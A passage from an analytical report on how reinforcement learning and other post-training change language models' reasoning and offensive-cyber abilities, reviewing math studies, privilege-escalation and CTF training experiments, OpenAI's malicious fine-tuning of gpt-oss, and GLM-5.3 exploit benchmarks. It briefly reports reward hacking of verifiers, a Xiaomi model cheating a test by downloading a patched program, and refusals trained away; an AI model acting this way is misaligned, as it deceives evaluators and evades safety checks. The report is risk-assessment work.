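One objection is that these runs were too short. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) tested longer training, and Wen and colleagues report that the team found new reasoning patterns. The team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration began. But it acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k, so its results don't refute the finding that training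 can reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

Wen and colleagues cite stronger counter-evidence from AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 project. Its trained model kept a statistically significant lead at up to 1,024 attempts, including on a later edition of LiveCodeBench. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' programming result, and it matters more for security than a mathematics result would, because exploits also have to pass an automatic test. The two projects used different models and training data, so the amount of training is only one possible reason for the disagreement. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title claims progress "beyond the base model".

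Wen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, using CoT-Pass@K, their measure that requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When a judge removed answers with faulty reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The effect was weaker on two easier sets of problems, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. They attribute the Minerva result to that benchmark's many physics questions and free-form answers, because DAPO-Qwen-32B had been trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

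The judge was an 8-billion-parameter language model distilled from a later version of R1. Wen and colleagues had it examine each solution several times and checked some of its judgements by hand. It may still favour long, explicit reasoning like its own and mark a short but sound solution as incomplete, which would lower the base model's score. Yue and colleagues had inspected some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found much less guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions inspected, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six.

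These samples are too small to be conclusive, and testing on easy arithmetic is a poor way to detect guessing on hard problems. Wen and colleagues' result is good evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning as well as final answers. It is weaker evidence that the trained model can solve problems the base model cannot, because it depends on the judge and on two contests with 30 problems each.

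### How a poor prompt can inflate the gain

Every measured improvement depends on the starting score, and a badly chosen prompt can make that score far too low. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with extra mathematics training, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They changed only the template, the standard text that surrounds each question. The model scored 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1-Zero template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 69.0% with no template. A developer who started from either template could therefore report a large gain that mostly came from undoing the template's damage.

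A related experiment used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which averaged 7.9% across five sets of problems with the R1-Zero template, 24.2% with Qwen's template and 33.1% with no template. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions raised all three averages to about 40%, a gain of about 32 points with the R1-Zero template and about 7 with no template. With Qwen's template, the best training questions were simple school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. Liu and colleagues concluded that training had reinforced sound habits the model already had, since school arithmetic could hardly have taught it competition mathematics.

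Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that a model trained to reason should at least beat its base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples. This is harder than it sounds, because worked examples can greatly improve a base model without any training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500.

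Liu and colleagues also examined the "wait", "aha" and similar remarks in R1-Zero's answers, which many readers had taken as a sign of new ability. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 questions and found that it already wrote such remarks before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

The growth in answer length may partly come from the training formula. GRPO usually divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token one. Training then favours long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter without losing accuracy overall. Longer answers can still help, as the jump after DeepSeek-AI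 raised the length limit suggests, but length alone is poor evidence of better reasoning.

### Training on random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran a more drastic control by replacing the correct reward with worse ones, including a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with every reward they tried:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
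|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Two other model families, Meta's Llama and OLMo2 (which has public training data), mostly stayed flat or got worse when the rewards carried no information. The advantage of correct rewards was also clearer on AIME 2025, which is newer than all these models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

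In the revised edition of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average, because good and bad answers are equally likely to receive them. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while a token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random updates tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

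One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it. If every answer had used code and nothing else had changed, the score would have risen only to 60.9%, but random rewards raised it to about 70.8%. The switch to code can therefore account for little more than half of the gain. Some of the rest may come from finishing more answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* notes that about 20% of this model's MATH-500 answers ended in repetition, which can prevent a final answer from appearing.

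Another possible explanation is that random rewards made Qwen better at recalling answers it had memorised. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the wording exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, its rate of exact completion fell to zero, so MATH-500 was almost certainly in its training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same hypothesis.

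To prevent the model from relying on memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. These results do not rule out the idea that noisy rewards help Qwen because it is good at mathematics, though Wu and colleagues conclude that they do. Long chains of arithmetic differ from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also report that correct rewards took the model past its previous ceiling. In their earlier comparison on MATH-500, however, the ceiling was the base model's score with 16 attempts, far fewer than Yue and colleagues allowed.

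*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training questions do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this doesn't answer the main concern, that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) offers a better objection. It describes work that found gains from random rewards in other model families too and calculated that the clipping effect was too small to explain them. The paper leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the results depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction came with the tokens. Even with random rewards, a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, and some updates happen to strengthen it.

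These explanations can all be partly right, since clipping could strengthen a habit of recalling answers as easily as a habit of writing code. If any of them is right, a higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. But the random-reward results don't mean that reinforcement learning is useless, because the correct reward matters on new problems and in models without the same habits.

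### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among a model's existing solutions, a developer who wants to add new ones needs another source, such as a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared several models built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including one trained by reinforcement learning with Liu and colleagues' recipe and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved more than the base model when given few attempts, but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

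This is good evidence that distillation can expand the range of problems a small model can solve. It is less useful for comparing the two methods, because the distilled model also benefited from the computation used to train R1. R1 could already produce the solutions that were new to the distilled model. Someone has to train the first strong model before anyone can distil it, and R1's training included large-scale reinforcement learning.

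Model size also affects the choice between distillation and reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero method had not worked well on a 32-billion-parameter model, whereas distillation had. DAPO later reported over 50% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning on a base model of that size. When Wen and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they reached about 44% after more than two weeks on 32 processors. Developers can also use both methods on a small model. Yue and colleagues suggest that distillation gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, and DeepCoder-14B, one of the programming models they tested, came from reinforcement learning on a distilled model.

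Open-weight reasoning models make distillation easier for outsiders. The developer of a closed model can hide the model's full reasoning and limit how many answers a customer collects, but anyone who runs R1 can record its complete reasoning on as many tasks as they can afford. A group without the means to train a strong reasoning model can still transfer some of R1's ability to a smaller model, which is cheaper to run and train further.

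### From mathematics and contest code to other work

The stages of R1's development give a rough measure of how far reasoning training carries over to other tasks. The table compares the model just before and just after its first round of reinforcement learning, which concentrated on reasoning:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 57.5% | 63.5% |
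| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 6.7% | 25.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 39.6% | 44.6% |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| ArenaHard (general answers, rated by a judge) | 77.0% | 73.2% |

The gains spread to science and practical programming, but unevenly. Code editing improved a lot, repair of real software improved by five points, and instruction following hardly changed. Part of the gain in mathematics only recovered what the model had lost in fine-tuning. The table also can't separate transfer from direct practice, because the training included programming tasks. The next stage of fine-tuning, which added software-engineering examples, brought the code-editing score to 44.8% but raised the software-repair score by only one point.

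DeepSeek-AI says it had not applied reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale because each attempt took too long to test. As a result, R1 was not much better than the earlier DeepSeek-V3 in that area. The modest transfer in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to models that have since trained directly on software tasks. It does suggest that training on real programs improves a model's ability to repair or attack them more than training on additional contest problems does.

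A lack of background knowledge also limits transfer. Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Llama-3.2-3B and saw very little improvement in mathematics. After further pre-training on mathematical text, the model gained much more from the same method. The same probably holds for security, where the background includes memory management and network configuration.

### From small models to large agents

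Most of these experiments used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent also receives new information as it works. A program's error message, for example, can lead it to an approach it would not otherwise have tried. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that training on repeated interaction might produce the discoveries they did not observe.

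Task length also affects the comparison. Suppose a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and training raises the success rate of each step from 70% to 95%. On a test of single steps, the base model would match the trained model within a few attempts, so the improvement would look like sharpening. On the whole task, if the steps are independent, the trained model succeeds about 19% of the time, while the base model needs more than 60,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 256 attempts, the base model would still be far behind, so the same improvement would look like discovery. Pass@256 results on contest problems therefore can't establish how training affects a model's ability to carry out a long intrusion.

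Experiments on small models may also understate the risk of reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can exploit an error in its verifier only if it can find it. The paper describes work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A larger agent with command-line access has many more ways to find such errors.

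The mathematics experiments are a better guide to how much ability a set of weights can already contain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored from 0% to 69% on the same problems depending on the prompt template, and Liu and colleagues raised its score on AIME 2024 to 43.3% with only 27 hours of training on eight processors. A developer who tests an open-weight model with an unsuitable prompt, or gives it only one attempt at each task, can badly underestimate what others will get out of it. For a security assessment, how much time and computing it takes to bring out the missing ability matters more than whether that ability is new or was hidden.

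## Controlled experiments: training open models on security tasks

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model on one security task, raising its success rate from 40.8% to 93.3%. The two training runs they kept cost an estimated $121 in computing, excluding the variants they tried and discarded.

Normann and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on privilege escalation, in which an intruder with an ordinary account on a machine gains full administrator rights. The model has 4 billion parameters and fits on a consumer graphics card. They first trained it on 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model, and then used reinforcement learning. They tested it on 12 Linux scenarios, with ten runs at each. A run could last up to 60 rounds, each consisting of one response from the model and the commands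 it issued, but the main measure was success within the first 20 rounds.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after supervised examples | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B after examples and reinforcement learning | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 100% |

With only five rounds, the trained model solved 78.3% of the scenarios, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and each success cost about 1/83 as much. In an earlier study, a professional tester with seven years' experience solved about 75% of the same scenarios, spending roughly five minutes on each.

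The model had not seen the details of the test scenarios, because the program that generated its training machines left out every password, file path and vulnerable program that appears in the test. But ten of the 12 scenarios involve types of weakness that the model had practised, and it solved all ten in every run. The researchers left one type of weakness out of training. The model solved that scenario in two runs out of ten, and the eight failures were its only ones in the test. Gemma 4 31B, which had no extra training, solved that scenario every time. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the background knowledge, which fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning did little for a model that knew little mathematics.

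Reinforcement learning turned 17 of the 25 remaining failures into successes. Eleven of the 17 were in two scenarios where the model had previously run out of rounds, so much of the improvement came from working faster and more reliably. Success on fresh machines peaked within the first 400 of 1,000 training steps and then fell, while success on the training machines stayed high. The fall was steepest when the reward favoured finishing in fewer rounds. Agents trained that way often tried a familiar exploit before checking whether the machine was vulnerable to it.

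Every test machine could be broken into, so the results don't show how often the model would waste time on a secure machine or report a weakness that isn't there.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

Two earlier studies used capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are contest puzzles that hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, which could run Python code, for about 250 steps on generated puzzles about weak encryption. Given eight attempts at each test puzzle, the model solved 88% of the puzzles at least once, but only 24% in a majority of its attempts.

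The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 35% in its introduction but 10% in its tables. The 10% covers all 50 test puzzles, whereas the paper describes the scores after training as results on the easy ones. If that description is right, the tables compare scores on two different sets of puzzles, and 35% is probably the fairer starting point. The training record also supports a figure above 10%, since about 10% of single attempts at easy puzzles succeeded early in training, and eight attempts should solve noticeably more than one.

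Part of the gain came from learning to use the tool. The untrained model often wrote valid code and then made up an answer instead of waiting for the code to run. The model's formatting improved mostly in the first 50 steps, but the share of attempts that found the flag rose gradually throughout training, from about 10% to 30%. The model solved hard puzzles so rarely that it learned to collect the small rewards for well-formed output instead, which is the problem of rare success that the theory predicts. Muzsai and colleagues therefore trained only on easy puzzles.

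The test puzzles were new but used the same types of encryption as the training puzzles. On picoCTF, a broader collection of 120 contest challenges, the same trained model gained one percentage point, while a version that had received hints during training gained 11 points and reached 18%. Most of these challenges come with files that the agent could not handle well, which limited how much it could gain. A third test used multiple-choice questions about cryptography, and the best trained model scored 19% with eight attempts per question. With as many attempts, random guessing would have scored about 66% even if each question had eight options and one right answer. The models were evidently failing to give answers in an acceptable form, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they understand cryptography.

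Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, attempted something closer to penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the first stage, it learned from more than 500 solutions written by human experts. In the second, it practised on live CTF challenges. Kong and colleagues also tested each stage separately, which makes the study unusually informative for its size. The table converts their percentages into the number of tasks solved within three attempts:

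| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised learning from expert solutions | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning from expert solutions | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on live challenges | 3 | 4 |
| Both kinds of reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |

The rise from one task to eight is unlikely to be luck, but the rise from three to six could easily be, as could most of the differences between the middle rows. Both training stages are called "reinforcement learning", but the first rewarded the model for choosing the expert's next command, which is close to imitation. Only the second rewarded it for what its commands achieved.

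It is unclear how many of the test tasks were new to the model. The expert solutions came from public practice sites, and Kong and colleagues report no check for overlap with either benchmark.

### A defensive case

Reinforcement learning can also improve the routine work of defenders. Threat-intelligence analysts read reports of flaws and attacks and translate them into standard categories, severity scores and recommended countermeasures. These outputs have reference answers that a program can check. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, trained four open-weight models on 16 such tasks and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Their average scores were:

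| Starting model | Untrained | Supervised learning from checked answers | GRPO | MinervaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 53.7 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 42.9 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 39.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

MinervaRL, the researchers' own method, combines reinforcement learning with supervised learning. When none of the model's attempts at a question fully succeeds, the researchers give it the correct answer and prompt it to explain that answer. They then train it to produce the explanation from the original question alone. This lets the model learn from questions it hasn't fully solved, but it means that the last column doesn't measure reinforcement learning by itself.

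Four of the 12 benchmarks match tasks used in training. GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by about 16 points on those four and about three on the other eight. Llama-3.2-3B gained about 27 points on the matching benchmarks and almost nothing on the others. But Qwen3-4B gained more on the others, at 25 points compared with 10 on the matching benchmarks.

Formatting probably explains much of Qwen's pattern. Both Qwen models were base models, and the grader treated answers it could not parse as empty. Qwen3-4B's score on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice quiz on general security knowledge, rose from 50.1 to 85.8. GRPO more likely taught the model to present knowledge it already had than to recall that many new facts, since the training contained no multiple-choice questions.

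Alam and colleagues took some care to test the models on new questions. For example, they trained on software flaws catalogued before 2025 and tested mainly on later ones. But they used a set that included 900 of the final test questions to decide which version of each model to keep, and this may have inflated the trained models' scores.

The effect on offensive skill was inconsistent. On a benchmark of exploiting programs, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 10.9 to 0.0 after GRPO but rose after MinervaRL. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), from a second defensive project, reports the effect of reinforcement learning separately from that of the supervised stage before it. Reinforcement learning added about six points on each of two tasks that involve classifying software flaws, and lowered the score on a test of security knowledge by 2.4 points.

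### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of its two gpt-oss reasoning models in August 2025, OpenAI ran the largest of these experiments to estimate what an attacker could do with them. It tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually tested how often a model refused dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

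Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker was a skilled team with good reinforcement-learning software, its own training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but that it could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this team, they used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and general ability did not suffer. They then trained it to solve CTF challenges in a command-line environment, using high-school, college-level and unclassified contest problems. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training. The final evaluation used professional-level challenges held out of training, along with five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

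The main comparison was with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. Even the most dangerous version of gpt-oss, produced by the extra training, performed worse than o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be well below "High" cyber capability, the level at which, under its safety framework, a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. This suggested that publishing gpt-oss would not give attackers a "High" capability, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

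Wallace and colleagues also considered marginal risk, the risk that gpt-oss adds beyond what attackers could already download. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance the frontier. They did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them and errs toward overstating gpt-oss's marginal risk.

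The argument from o3 is less secure because it depends on where OpenAI draws the line for "High", and OpenAI has not published clear criteria. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this concern when it reviewed the method before release. OpenAI replied that its decision process is holistic, and later said that it had internal thresholds for biology, which it did not share. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The review was narrow, since OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI also required METR to sign a nondisclosure agreement and submit its account for approval. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

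The choice of attacker also limits what the results can show. METR notes that the threat model excludes a better-funded company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. Even the assumed attacker has more time than OpenAI had, because the weights remain available as training methods and harnesses improve. A poor result in August 2025 is good evidence of what a capable team could do then, but weaker evidence of what someone could do with the same weights two years later.

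The tests were also easier than many real attacks. Wallace and colleagues say the cyber ranges were less complex than real company networks and that a security professional could probably solve all of them. This supports their conclusion, since a model that fails easy exercises is unlikely to manage hard ones. The same tests would be much less useful for a stronger model, because a high score wouldn't show how dangerous the model was.

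Later open-weight models appear to be far stronger, although measuring the difference precisely would require running them on OpenAI's own tests. The best available comparison is indirect. On CyberGym, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same month as gpt-oss, scored 22.0%, and GLM-5.3 scored more than 77% a year later. Better harnesses account for some of that gain, but the gap is still too large for the gpt-oss result to offer much reassurance about the open-weight models of 2026.

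The privilege-escalation study shows a similar change between two models from one developer. Within 20 rounds, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5% of runs and V4 Flash in 99.2%. V3.2 reached 92.5% with 60 rounds, so the newer model's advantage on this benchmark came in large part from needing fewer rounds.

### What produced the gains

The effect of supervised fine-tuning varied widely across these studies. It gave Normann and colleagues their largest improvement, 38 points compared with 14 from reinforcement learning, but Kong and colleagues saw no gain from it. Wallace and colleagues found both supervised fine-tuning and changes to the harness "minimally effective" for cyber, though they tried them only briefly.

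The quality of the examples may explain part of this. Normann and colleagues' examples came from a model working in the same environment as the student, and included its full reasoning. When they removed the reasoning, the student's success rate on fresh machines dropped from 73.2% to 56.4%. Kong and colleagues started with written solutions that mostly recorded commands, so they used another language model to reconstruct what the expert might have been thinking. gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and may have had little left to learn from examples.

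It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning could have achieved alone, because Normann and colleagues applied it only after the supervised stage. The untrained model already succeeded in 40.8% of runs, which would have given reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on, so skipping the supervised examples might have lowered the success rate by less than the full 38 points. Running reinforcement learning without the supervised stage would be an inexpensive way to test this.

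A better harness can help a strong model more than training helps a weak one. On Muzsai and colleagues' encryption puzzles, access to Python raised o3's score with eight attempts from 32% to 92% without further training. It raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, before reinforcement learning, only from 2% to 10%. The small model needed reinforcement learning to use Python well, which o3 could do immediately.

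Normann and colleagues used the same harness before and after training, so a change of harness can't explain their result. However, the size of the gain depended on the prompt. In a separate check, shortening the instructions cut the untrained model's success rate from 42.1% to 21.7%, while the fully trained model stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. Training therefore appeared to add less than 50 percentage points with detailed instructions and more than 66 with minimal ones.

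None of these studies settles whether reinforcement learning taught the models anything new, because none repeats the test Yue and colleagues ran in mathematics, which gave the untrained model hundreds of attempts. Muzsai and colleagues stop at eight attempts, and Kong and colleagues at three. Alam and colleagues also go up to eight, but they compare their two trained versions only with each other, not with the untrained models.

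All of these experiments also train on security tasks, so they don't show whether practice in ordinary programming makes a model better at attacking software. For general-purpose models, that question matters at least as much. Wallace and colleagues mention that dangerous capabilities could arise as a by-product of training for harmless ones, but their own cyber training used CTF challenges. The Foundation AI project mixed security tasks with mathematics and instruction following, so it can't isolate the effect of programming practice either. None of the studies here ran a clean test, which would train two copies of one base model with equal compute, one on ordinary programming and the other on something unrelated such as mathematics. The test would then compare how well the two models find and exploit flaws.

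## Developers' records: more post-training on the same base model

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are several times larger than any model in the security experiments. Z.ai and Xiaomi have published scores for models of this size at different points in their training. These records come from commercial development and were not designed to isolate a single cause, but they show how much post-training can change a model that is already strong.

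### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier. The Italian technology company noze, in an analysis also titled *GLM-5.3*, quotes Z.ai's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." More parameters or more pre-training therefore can't explain the difference between the two models. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, and its model card give these scores:

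| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Capabilities gained from a browser flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Working exploits, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Working exploits, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line work | 4.6% | 28.3% |
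| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Z.ai Code Bench | Realistic coding requests | 23.4% | 34.5% |

Z.ai's starting model, GLM-5.2, was already capable enough to produce the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

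Z.ai observes that the improvement was larger on benchmarks further along the path to a full attack, and that GLM-5.3 also trails the best closed models by more on those benchmarks. How much larger the improvement was depends on the measure. In percentage points, ExploitBench rose most, by 30, while ExploitGym rose by about 10 at six hours. A score that starts at 77%, as on CyberGym, has less room to rise than one that starts at 4%, as on ExploitGym. The odds, or successes per failure, account for this difference. They rose by a factor of 1.6 on CyberGym and 3.7 on ExploitGym at six hours, which is consistent with Z.ai's observation.

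It may have little to do with security, however. The coding scores follow the same pattern, with a small gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sixfold rise on its harder successor. Exploitation tasks take many steps, so a model that became more reliable at each step would complete far more of them, even if it had learned nothing specific to attacks.

Greater speed explains little of the change, because GLM-5.2 completed only 39 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, far fewer than GLM-5.3 completed in two hours. GLM-5.3 did use fewer tokens on Code Bench, about 75,000 per task compared with 96,000, which helps under a time limit.

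An earlier pair of models from the same company shows a similar jump. CyberGym's public leaderboard lists scores of 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, both submitted by Z.ai. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site drawing on reporting by The Decoder, describes GLM-5.1 as a post-training upgrade with an unchanged architecture. If that is right, post-training had already added about 25 points within a few months.

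### How far the cyber gains were "emergent"

Z.ai says it added vulnerability-discovery data and environments (simulated workspaces in which the model attempts tasks) to GLM-5.3's post-training. Axios likewise reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai calls the model's cyber capability "emergent", but that word usually describes an ability that appears without training aimed at it, so it doesn't fit the model's ability to find flaws.

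The business news site KrASIA, by contrast, reports that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model, and that the capabilities appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning on longer and more varied software work. Both accounts could be accurate if security was a small part of a programme devoted mostly to coding, though Z.ai would still have trained the model directly on security.

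The word fits exploitation better. Z.ai says it expected the model to get better at finding flaws and reasoning about them, but was surprised when the model began to plan complete exploit chains. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also distinguishes the intended gain in discovery from the unintended gain in exploitation. But it attributes the gain in exploitation to rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities, and if the training included such rewards, exploitation was trained too. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it included any exploitation tasks.

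Even if it didn't, some improvement in exploitation would be unsurprising. Triggering a flaw is the first step of most exploits, and the rest depends on skills that GLM-5.3 practised at length in its coding environments, including debugging and following a plan for hours. Some of these tasks would take an experienced engineer several days. In one, the model had to find out why a system for training other models was slow, fix it, and measure the improvement.

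### What else could explain GLM-5.3's scores

Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (GLM-5-Team, 2026), the technical report on the earlier model, describes several post-training stages beyond supervised fine-tuning, ending with distillation from the model's own earlier versions. Z.ai gives no scores for GLM-5.3 between stages, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributed.

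It is also unclear whether the new training started from the finished GLM-5.2 or from its base model. DeepLearning.AI says Z.ai fine-tuned the finished model, but Z.ai says only that the two models share a base. If Z.ai did continue from the finished model, the table shows the effect of additional training; otherwise it compares two complete post-training programmes.

The scores are Z.ai's own, although outside measurements support a general improvement. GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The footnotes to the *GLM-5.3* model card describe how Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on the three cyber benchmarks, but not how it ran GLM-5.2, so a change of harness or settings could account for some of the difference between their scores.

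The CyberGym and ExploitGym figures come from single runs. With 1,507 tasks, chance can shift a CyberGym score by about a point in either direction. GLM-5.3's seven-point gain over GLM-5.2 is too large to be chance, but its lead of less than a point over the best closed models could be. On ExploitBench, Z.ai counted a capability if the model reached it in any of three revisions of a task, so the result is closer to a best of three than to a typical attempt.

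Z.ai also restricted the agent's internet access to prevent cheating, but let it install software from two sites. Xiaomi caught its own model using package installation to download a newer version of a program and find the answer by reading the fix. There is no evidence that GLM-5.3 did this in the cyber tests, but the restriction might not have stopped it.

Comparisons with other models are even weaker. In a later *GLM-5.3* analysis, noze points out that Z.ai did not list GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 among the models it had run on ExploitGym. The scores for those two models come from elsewhere. Z.ai gives GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% on ExploitBench, while Xiaomi gives it 78.5%. Z.ai's documentation also credits Mythos 5 with scores that its model card lists under Fable 5.

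The two-hour limit on ExploitGym isn't clock time either, because Z.ai adjusted for each model's usual serving speed, which it put at 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze takes this to mean that every model got the same number of tokens. The footnote could equally mean that GLM-5.3 had about 830,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 only 290,000. In that case, it would be fairer to compare GLM-5.3's 105 tasks in two hours with Kimi K3's 70 in six hours than with its 36 in two.

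### The distillation allegation

Distillation from a closed model would also count as post-training. In June 2026, researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The article gives no evidence for the claim, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

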